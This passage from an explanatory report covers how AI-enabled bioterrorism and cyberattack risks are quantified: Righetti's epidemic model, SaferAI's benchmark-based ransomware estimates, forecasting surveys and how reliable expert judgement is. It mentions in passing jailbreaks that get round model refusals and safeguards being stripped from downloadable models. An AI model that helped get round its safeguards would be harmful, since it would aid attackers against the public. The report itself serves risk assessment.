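In a more severe scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach about 52,000 because each epidemic would be deadlier.

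All these figures are for models without additional safeguards, because Righetti wanted to help decision-makers judge what such safeguards would be worth. The figures don't estimate the risk from a product that blocks dangerous requests.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting events) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it. They gave their own range for each factor, saw what the model implied, and could then give a different final estimate.

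The reviewers' median estimates were close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. The medians also don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. Some of their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

The six experts also expected a much smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. Their median for expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, from 5,000 to 7,000, while his estimate rose by 12,000. One or two people can shift the median of such a small group, so the exact gap means little. Still, it suggests that they and Righetti agree on the overall level of risk but not on how much of it comes from AI.

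The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. One reviewer did not think AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would continue to limit the number of attempts. Three considered it too speculative to raise the estimate of intent because of AI. Reviewers also disagreed about whether scientific training makes people more or less likely to become radicalised, which affects the estimated difference in intent between PhDs and everyone else.

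### Which factors a test can inform

An uplift study can measure laboratory success. Righetti considers the evidence weak and expects such studies to improve it. Planning exercises and tests of security measures can inform estimates of operational success. A panel of experts could inform estimates of the last two factors by judging whether a model helps identify more dangerous viruses, but those judgments would only be opinions.

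No test of a model can measure the remaining two factors, the number of people with the means and their intent. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to improve the estimate of intent with private information. A company testing its own model before release would normally lack this information, so it would have to use an outside estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 100.

The available laboratory evidence also doesn't establish the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario. Hong and colleagues found no such rise in the Active Site trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, although they could not firmly rule one out. Their result can't simply replace his hypothetical one, because they tested older models on a harmless stand-in task. Their comparison group also had no AI, whereas his has models from 2023, and his participants would have to buy many of their own materials.

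In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) draw a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of model. They wanted to derive common minimum thresholds for AI companies from expected harm, and they produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number, so they use the model to identify what evidence is missing. This is compatible with Righetti's work, since he offers his figures to expose assumptions, not as a regulatory limit.

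### Objections to the model

Some critics think the field focuses on the wrong attacker. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that the focus on lone virus terrorists leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*). Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were also more worried about sophisticated actors than novices.

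Righetti's own baseline partly supports them. He puts the yearly chance of an attack by someone with a laboratory PhD at 0.35%, compared with 0.1% for science graduates, even though graduates outnumber PhDs by more than 100 to one. Trials with novices therefore provide little evidence about the group that contributes most to his estimate of today's risk. He studies novices because AI could change their abilities more.

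We can't tell from the historical record why biological attacks are rare. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, which makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge stops people. Many people could want to carry out an attack but lack the ability, or many could have the ability but not want to use it. AI help would add far more risk in the first case. Righetti has to choose separate values for ability and intent, but the low number of attacks mainly constrains their product.

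Multiplying many factors can also introduce errors. Righetti warned reviewers that such models tend to underestimate the result, because people forget that someone who succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. One reviewer found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to separate, and five questioned how useful the operational factor was.

Disputes over such estimates predate language models. In August 2006, a committee of the National Research Council began reviewing the US Department of Homeland Security's attempt to assess the risk of bioterrorism. Righetti follows advice from the earlier literature to keep models simple, explain the numbers in words and include a range of expert opinion. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes another measure for AI, meant to correspond to expected casualties per incident.

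That makes the estimate easier to criticise but not easier to test against events. The chance of no epidemic in a decade is over 98% if the annual risk is 0.15%, and still about 90% if it is 1.0%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore give little evidence about which figure was right. Murray and colleagues' hope of proving a risk model wrong is more realistic for frequent crimes than for events this rare.

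### Whether the result crosses a threshold

Suppose a regulator limited expected deaths from lone attackers to 1,000 a year. Righetti's central estimate is above that limit even without AI, so the total would exceed it whatever a new model could do. If the limit applied only to the increase, his estimate of 12,000 additional deaths would also exceed it, as would the reviewers' smaller estimate. The regulator would need to specify whether the limit applied to the total or to the increase.

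The answer is less clear for a limit of $100 billion. Righetti converts deaths into money using a US government value of about $8.75 million for preventing one death. The 12,000 additional deaths then come to about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. He also mentions a global figure of $3 million per death, which would reduce the total to about $36 billion. The reviewers' medians differ by 6,000 deaths, which would come to about $50 billion even at the higher value. Including economic losses would raise all of these amounts.

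Righetti uses the $100 billion figure to argue that his scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". However, that definition describes the size of a harm, not its yearly average. The death of thousands of people also meets the definition, and every epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000. On that reading, even the baseline scenario involves severe harm, and the open question is how likely that harm has to be before OpenAI should act.

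California's threshold of 50 people raises the same problem. Every epidemic in the model kills at least 200 times that many people, so an estimate of deaths can't settle whether an AI model crosses the threshold. The answer depends on what probability counts as "material", which is unstated. Righetti's estimate of 1.0% a year and the reviewers' 0.6% would both be above a cutoff of 0.5% and below one of 2%. Subtracting the baseline leaves about 0.9 percentage points for Righetti and 0.5 for the reviewers, so only Righetti's estimate would exceed a cutoff of 0.7 points.

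The model also doesn't estimate the probability that California's definition requires. In Righetti's baseline, the yearly chance of an attack is about 1%, but the chance of an epidemic is only 0.15%, because most attacks would kill fewer than 10,000 people. Some of those smaller attacks would still kill or seriously injure more than 50, so the chance of exceeding California's threshold in this scenario is between 0.15% and 1% a year without any added risk from AI. Righetti doesn't estimate where in that range it falls.

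## Can cyber test results be converted into dollars of damage?

Cybercrime should be easier to put a price on than bioterrorism, because attacks happen every day and victims can report their losses. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a detailed attempt in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. For ransomware against small companies, the estimates range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year with the AI available at the time.

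### SaferAI's six steps

The method, which Murray and colleagues set out in a companion paper, works as follows:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors of the formula for expected harm: attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success.
3. Estimate the factors without AI, to get a baseline.
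4. Pick test scores that might indicate how far AI changes each factor.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for yearly damage.

For the first step, SaferAI sorted attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the best-resourced state units, and worked through the possible combinations with four cybersecurity experts. The nine resulting scenarios include phishing by amateurs, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage by a leading state. SaferAI kept only scenarios where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the average increase across the nine would probably overstate the effect on cybercrime as a whole.

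The baseline, an estimate of damage without AI, uses figures from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before attackers adopted AI widely. These figures differ widely. One company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 in early 2025, while another gave $2.73 million for 2024. Two sources suggested that about 30% of victims pay, but a large survey found at least 56%, perhaps because it asked companies about their worst incident. The baseline could therefore be several times too high or too low, even before the effect of AI is added.

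The simulation in the last step works much like Righetti's, except that each run takes all its values from one expert, picked at random, so no run mixes a pessimist's answers with an optimist's.

### How a test score enters the calculation

SaferAI considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench, partly because models were still far from solving them. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses in their software.

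SaferAI ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and had experts base their estimates on that ranking rather than on percentage scores. For example, it asked how likely a certain attacker would be to complete a certain step with a model that could solve every task up to a given one. Cybench already has a measure of difficulty, the time the fastest human team took to solve each task. BountyBench has none, so SaferAI had language models rank its tasks and asked a human expert to check part of the ranking.

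Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best published result on BountyBench at the time came from a system that had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would bring the total to 120, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This credits the system with 12 easy tasks it had failed and ignores three hard ones it had solved. If those hard tasks matter most for real attacks, the conversion understates the risk.

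Some factors also have little to do with either benchmark. SaferAI used Cybench as the indicator for ransom negotiations because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this. Neither benchmark measures how well a model can deceive people, which is the main skill in phishing.

### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated more damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase, because models can research victims and write them personal emails. That result is one of the hardest to connect to the benchmarks, because they don't measure persuasion.

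The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where estimated damage fell. One explanation was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The other was that the estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had pulled up the baseline average. Part of the fall may therefore be a statistical artifact.

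The estimates rose again when SaferAI assumed a model that could solve even the hardest of the selected tasks. No single one of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks attract more police attention.

The calculations assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first.

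### Ransomware against small companies

The scenario with the most published detail concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. SaferAI estimated that, without AI, ten such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cost about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives $102 million in damage a year.

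| Factor | Without AI | With late-2025 AI, most likely value | With late-2025 AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.8 million |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | 34% | 12% to 63% |
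| Ransom if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $192,000 to $1.1 million |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

SaferAI calculated the two totals differently, so the fact that they are almost the same doesn't mean AI had no effect. The baseline total, without AI, is a product of best guesses, while the total with AI is the most common result in 100,000 simulations. When several uncertain values are multiplied, the most common result can be far below the product of the best guesses. This probably explains why the chance of success appears to fall from 6.4% to 1.6%, even though the most likely value rose for most steps in an attack. Multiplying the most likely values with AI, as SaferAI did for the baseline, gives about $260 million, or two and a half times the baseline total.

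The width of the range matters more than either total because its upper end is about 200 times its lower end, even though it covers only uncertainty about the yearly average. For a model able to solve the hardest tasks, the most likely total is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Both ranges include $1 billion, but damage on that scale would come from hundreds or thousands of separate attacks, and California's law requires it to come from a single incident.

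### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this scenario. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The specialists then discussed their answers and estimated again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

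The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may partly be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the experts also had real differences of opinion. In the discussion, some thought AI would let newcomers start ransomware businesses. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, since newcomers also need money and a reputation that makes victims take their threats seriously.

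For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the human panel. The table's with-AI figures come from that run.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the method multiplies the factors, and the human panel's estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large. The human estimates were higher even though they assumed a less capable model. The human panel's marker for current ability was a Cybench puzzle that took the fastest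 human team 11 minutes, while the simulated experts' marker was one that took 43 minutes. If the human panel was closer to the truth, the table's total with AI is much too low.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because the five personas were too similar. They sometimes estimated less damage for a harder task than for an easier one. This was inconsistent, because SaferAI had told them that the model could also solve all the easier tasks.

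### When models outgrow the benchmarks

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% later that year. The best BountyBench score SaferAI could use was 12.5%, but the public leaderboard lacked newer models, so SaferAI suspected its estimates were already too low.

Once a model can do the hardest task the experts considered, SaferAI's method gives the same estimate for it as for any stronger model, even if the stronger one could cause far more damage. SaferAI would then have to choose harder tests and ask experts to map them to the factors again. A human panel takes eight weeks per scenario, so it would struggle to keep up with new releases.

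Anterola and colleagues point to one of the harder tests, in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network built for testing. They consider it the best public stand-in for the abilities that AI companies worry about, but not a direct estimate of how often real criminals would succeed. Experts would still have to judge how the result relates to real attacks.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested that experts skip the benchmarks, learn everything known about a model, and estimate the damage directly. The commenter thought benchmark scores were little help in judging the likely impact of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Direct estimates would avoid both tests that models have outgrown and errors that build up through multiplication. But if an estimate turned out to be wrong, it would be harder to find the faulty assumption unless the experts had also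 explained their reasoning, as the commenter recommended.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked forecasters directly about financial losses from cybercrime. For many of its questions, forecasters considered specific scenarios of AI progress, which helps separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that exists anyway.

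### An estimate for computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) combined a risk model with direct estimates. They considered only worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) that destroy or lock data. They estimate that the two best-known cases, both in 2017, caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) in damage. No other worm of this kind caused $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, so they put the historical average at roughly $1 billion a year.

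Their estimate, like Righetti's for epidemics, starts from a hypothetical trial result, in which AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop, within three months, the kind of powerful attack tool that made the 2017 worms possible. Between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered each round of the survey.

This assumption roughly tripled the respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. It also raised their median estimate of total expected damage two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it covered only the first major attack. The chance of a $10 billion worm is closer to what California's definition requires than a yearly total is, because it concerns a single event, but California's threshold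 is $1 billion.

These figures assume that anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards. The median respondents thought that safeguards, or giving defenders early access, would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

The estimate depends on what attackers can achieve, not on a test score, so it can't become obsolete the way a benchmark can. But it has no measured result to start from. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, finished in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected 2029. They now consider both forecasts conservative because Claude Mythos was much better at developing such tools than earlier models. They did not think their condition had been met, since Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards, but they could not rule out that such a version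 would meet it.

### More vulnerabilities in 2026

If AI is making attacks easier, some sign of it should appear in security records. The clearest change in 2026 was a rise in the number of known software flaws. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities by 13 November. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reports a total above 100,000. Another tracker counted slightly fewer for 2026 and 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

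When someone finds and reports a vulnerability, the software's maker can often fix it before criminals use it, so a recorded vulnerability doesn't necessarily lead to an attack. VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. Among AI-discovered flaws, the share was about 1% in July, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

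At a constant share of 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would still have risen with the total, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google's security researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Their counts are far lower, presumably because they define exploitation more narrowly.

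Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig, the researchers attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, not to an increase in previously unknown flaws. This supports the direction of SaferAI's estimates but can't confirm their size, because an exploited flaw might affect one company or thousands, and counts of discovered and exploited flaws don't include the cost.

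### Losses from AI-assisted attacks

There appears to be no published total for losses from AI-assisted attacks, and even the total for all cybercrime is very uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its own estimate, based on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for worldwide security spending, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes online fraud as well as hacking, but excludes indirect costs such as lost business and stolen intellectual property.

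Relative to that total, a 0.2% increase in cybercrime due to AI would add $1 billion in damage, and a 20% increase would add $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect such gradual increases directly. Many victims never report their losses, and countries define cybercrime differently. AI could also reduce losses by helping defenders, so the total could stay stable even if AI also helped attackers.

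This makes it hard for SaferAI to check its results against events, and it has not yet done so. Even the upper end of its range for small-company ransomware, $1.75 billion, is only 0.35% of the estimated global total. A useful check would need reliable records of that kind of attack from before and after criminals began using AI. SaferAI already had trouble finding such records for its baseline, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and companies often hide their losses.

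Expert opinion doesn't settle how test results translate into damage either. Participants at a January 2026 meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative", but they met before the large improvement that Halstead and Righetti describe. The Bank for International Settlements identifies ransomware as the leading source of cyber losses, but considers it unclear whether the newest models will help attackers or defenders more.

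Lukosiute and colleagues recommend looking for more specific signs than total losses. Researchers could track how often malware contains AI-written code, how criminals discuss AI tools in online forums, and whether fraud operations are hiring fewer people. This evidence could show that criminals were using AI more, but researchers would still have to estimate how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

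## How reliable are the expert judgements behind the estimates?

Righetti's estimate for epidemics and SaferAI's for cyberattacks both rely on experts for numbers that nobody can measure. Experts in this field have a mixed record. Most expected AI to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Their estimates of how many people would die as a result are almost entirely untested.

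### Why nobody can count the events

The simplest way to estimate a yearly probability is to count past events and divide by the number of years. The count is often zero for the disasters that the new AI laws address.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament, the XPT, in which 169 people forecast global catastrophes. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters generally gave lower figures for catastrophic biological risks than specialists did. Participants also disagreed about which past events to count. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected uses of biological weapons, or near misses in laboratories. Most counted only attacks that had killed as many people as the question specified, which gave a historical frequency of zero for most of the questions about biological weapons. Because a first attack was still possible,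 they had to judge how far above zero to set the risk.

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the records rarely show what AI contributed. Jackson and colleagues see the heavy use of expert judgement partly as a way to compensate for the limits of current tests. Most tests compare models under controlled conditions, while a risk model needs data on what happens when attackers adapt and attacks have many steps. Better tests would reduce the need for expert judgement and also improve it, because experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

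### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation replaces open discussion with a fixed procedure. In the 2022 tournament, participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed the forecasts and drafted a shared document with the best argument for the team's median, plausible arguments for higher and lower figures, and the main disagreements. The institute reported the median of each group's final answers.

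This procedure can correct several kinds of error. People who answer alone first are less likely to copy the most confident person in the room. Written reasons help show when two people have understood a question differently. Using the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, which can be large. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked experts about the risk of a nuclear attack within five years. The average answer was 16.4% (CBS News), but the median was 10% (Disarmament Documentation, *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years*, 2005).

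Elicitation can't supply knowledge that no participant has, and the result depends on who takes part. The tournament had 14 specialists in biological risk, seven of whom completed the final survey. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating them as representative of the field.

Those seven specialists put the chance that pathogens cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, about 80 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012%. The institute had kept this question out of the team discussions because it worried that participants might produce dangerous information. On narrower questions that the teams did discuss, such as laboratory leaks, the two groups gave fairly similar answers. Discussion may have brought their answers closer, or the narrower questions may have been easier to agree on. Organisers may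 have to do without team discussions on the most dangerous subjects.

People who understand both AI and the relevant threat are also hard to find. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought superforecasters could partly make up for the shortage, while others doubted that they could answer highly technical questions. Simulated experts of the kind SaferAI used are cheaper, but using them is circular, because the estimates of language models' danger then come from a language model.

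### The 2025 survey on epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) is the most direct survey of expert opinion on AI and biological risk. It covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The institute asked participants for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also answered the question for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular capabilities. The table shows the median expert's answers in four cases.

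| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The safeguards in the last row were measures against "jailbreaks" (ways of getting round a model's refusals) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed about nine-tenths of the increase. This scenario also assumed that the most advanced models stayed proprietary, so the reduction would not apply if people could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

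The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts estimated a slightly lower risk if half of non-experts could make influenza virus than if a model did well on a written test, even though the first would bring the world much closer to an attack. The difference is small and may be chance, but it suggests that the experts were responding to the general idea of more dangerous AI as much as to the specific ability.

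The 1.5% figure doesn't isolate the effect of virology knowledge either. If AI passes that test early, it is probably also advancing quickly in other ways, and experts may have included the dangers from those advances in their answers.

The error bars on the institute's chart show the uncertainty in the median, not how far apart individual experts were. A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a better idea of how much experts disagree. It asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Righetti's reviewers and SaferAI's cyber experts also disagreed widely on some of the inputs to those models.

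Neither survey asked about harm at the scale in the state laws. The probability of more than 50 deaths must be at least as high as the probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and could be many times higher because smaller attacks and accidents are easier to cause. The surveys' estimates are therefore only a minimum for the total risk of more than 50 deaths, with or without AI.

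### Errors about the pace of AI

Most participants in the July 2025 study expected the capabilities in question to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 with SecureBio and found that the model already matched the best team of virologists as of April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. A company that had scheduled its safeguards using these forecasts would have been about five years late.

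Other forecasts have had the same problem. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

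Todd made similar mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He thinks this was partly because he misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. There may therefore be less time to prepare than a low score on a dangerous-capability test suggests.

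Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right that it would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

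Errors about timing matter most to people planning years ahead. A developer with a finished model can test it for a capability instead of relying on a forecast. The harder question for that developer is how much harm the capability would lead to.

### Errors about what a capability leads to

Researchers have partly tested how reliable these judgements are. Before the Active Site trial's results came out, the institute asked its 77 respondents how many novices would complete the three central laboratory tasks.

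| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, an error far too large to be chance in a group of 77 novices. The virologists forecast least accurately even though they knew the laboratory work best, and they may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so their exact figures are uncertain.

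The respondents therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices, while those in the earlier study had expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did. These errors don't cancel out, because when a model knows enough is a separate question from what people can do with that knowledge. The trial also doesn't test the other steps that lead to harm.

The later survey, which the institute carried out after o3 had matched the virologists, also casts doubt on the answers to the hypothetical questions. If experts had reacted to that result as the 1.5% estimate predicted, the new median should have been near 1.5%, but it was still 0.3%. The difference may be because the participants and the question were somewhat different, or because some participants didn't know about o3. People may also overestimate how much a future test result will change their minds.

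After learning the trial results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What could test the estimates

A long period without attacks puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the yearly probability of an attack were 6%, fewer than one in twenty 50-year periods would pass without one, so 50 years without an attack would be good evidence against a risk that high. Ruling out a yearly probability of 1.5% with the same confidence would take about 200 years without an attack, and ruling out 0.3% would take about 1,000. Attack-free years before capable AI are also weak evidence of the risk once it exists.

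The 2005 nuclear survey shows how little evidence a shorter period provides about whether an estimate was right. The experts' average estimate for a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2%, and none happened. But the chance of no attack was still 71% if their estimate was correct, compared with 99% if the true risk was 1%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4. Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, that past events provide little information for checking predictions about rare ones.

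Even deciding whether a forecast event happened can require expert judgement. For the question about laboratory leaks, the organisers of the 2022 tournament planned to ask a panel of experts how likely it was that each deadly outbreak had come from a laboratory. If the panel said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

Incident records contain more events, especially for cyberattacks, but they often omit the information a risk model needs. Jackson and colleagues note that vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was. Damage figures also vary between sources, as SaferAI found when it built its baseline.

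Near misses, such as foiled plots, happen more often than disasters, so they could provide evidence sooner. Analysts would still have to estimate what share of near misses would have ended in mass casualties, and few people document them well. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for companies that report dangers in good faith and an independent body to collect the information. They cited NASA's reporting system for aviation safety.

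Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. Williams suggests questions such as what share of DNA companies will screen their orders. The Active Site survey similarly asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial, and the institute looked separately at the 15 who predicted them best. These 15 still disagreed widely about outbreak risk. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

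The full group's estimates moved closer together in the follow-up survey, but by then respondents had seen the trial result and one another's forecasts, so greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy.

When outcomes are unavailable, researchers can still check the model itself. They can change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result most, then run experiments on those. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and consider it underexplored. It could correct individual inputs, such as novices' success rate, but it can't show that the final number of deaths is right.

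### Where practitioners agree and disagree

The workshop participants broadly agreed that benchmarks should match specific risk scenarios. They also increasingly agreed that the field needs several risk models instead of one. Similar results from models built on different assumptions are more trustworthy, and when results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. Most participants thought that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should prompt a revision of the risk models, but they did not agree on how often to revise them.

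They disagreed more about how detailed a risk model should be. A detailed model can represent an attack more faithfully, but it needs more estimates, and the factors may affect one another. Five factors form ten pairs that might be linked, while ten factors, the number SaferAI's human experts had to estimate, form 45. Most current models assume the factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Estimating all the links could add so much uncertainty that a simpler model would be more useful.

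Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Poor incident reporting seems closer to the second kind, and could improve if companies and governments made the effort. More effort may not make it possible to check estimates for events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues accept that some open problems may need constant management because they have no complete solution.

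### Useful numbers and false precision

Righetti defends numerical estimates by arguing that they show which assumptions experts disagree about. He gives the example of Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism using similar models, so readers can compare their inputs to find out why.

A figure such as 0.3% can be mistaken for a measurement. Some workshop participants worried that detailed models built on poor data would create a false sense of accuracy, and Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in the assumptions can produce very different results. Giving a range or rounding to the nearest power of ten helps avoid false precision. The accuracy of the total also matters less when comparing safeguards, the kind of use SaferAI recommends for its results.

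Disagreement among experts matters more with a risk threshold, because someone has to decide whether the estimate is above or below it. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 0.1% a year on the risk of an outbreak as large as the one in the institute's later survey. The median respondent's original estimate was three times that limit, but a quarter of respondents gave estimates no more than a twentieth of it. If the regulator adopted the median, it would be enforcing the limit even though many of its own advisers thought the risk was far below it.

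## How much of the harm would count as the model's contribution?

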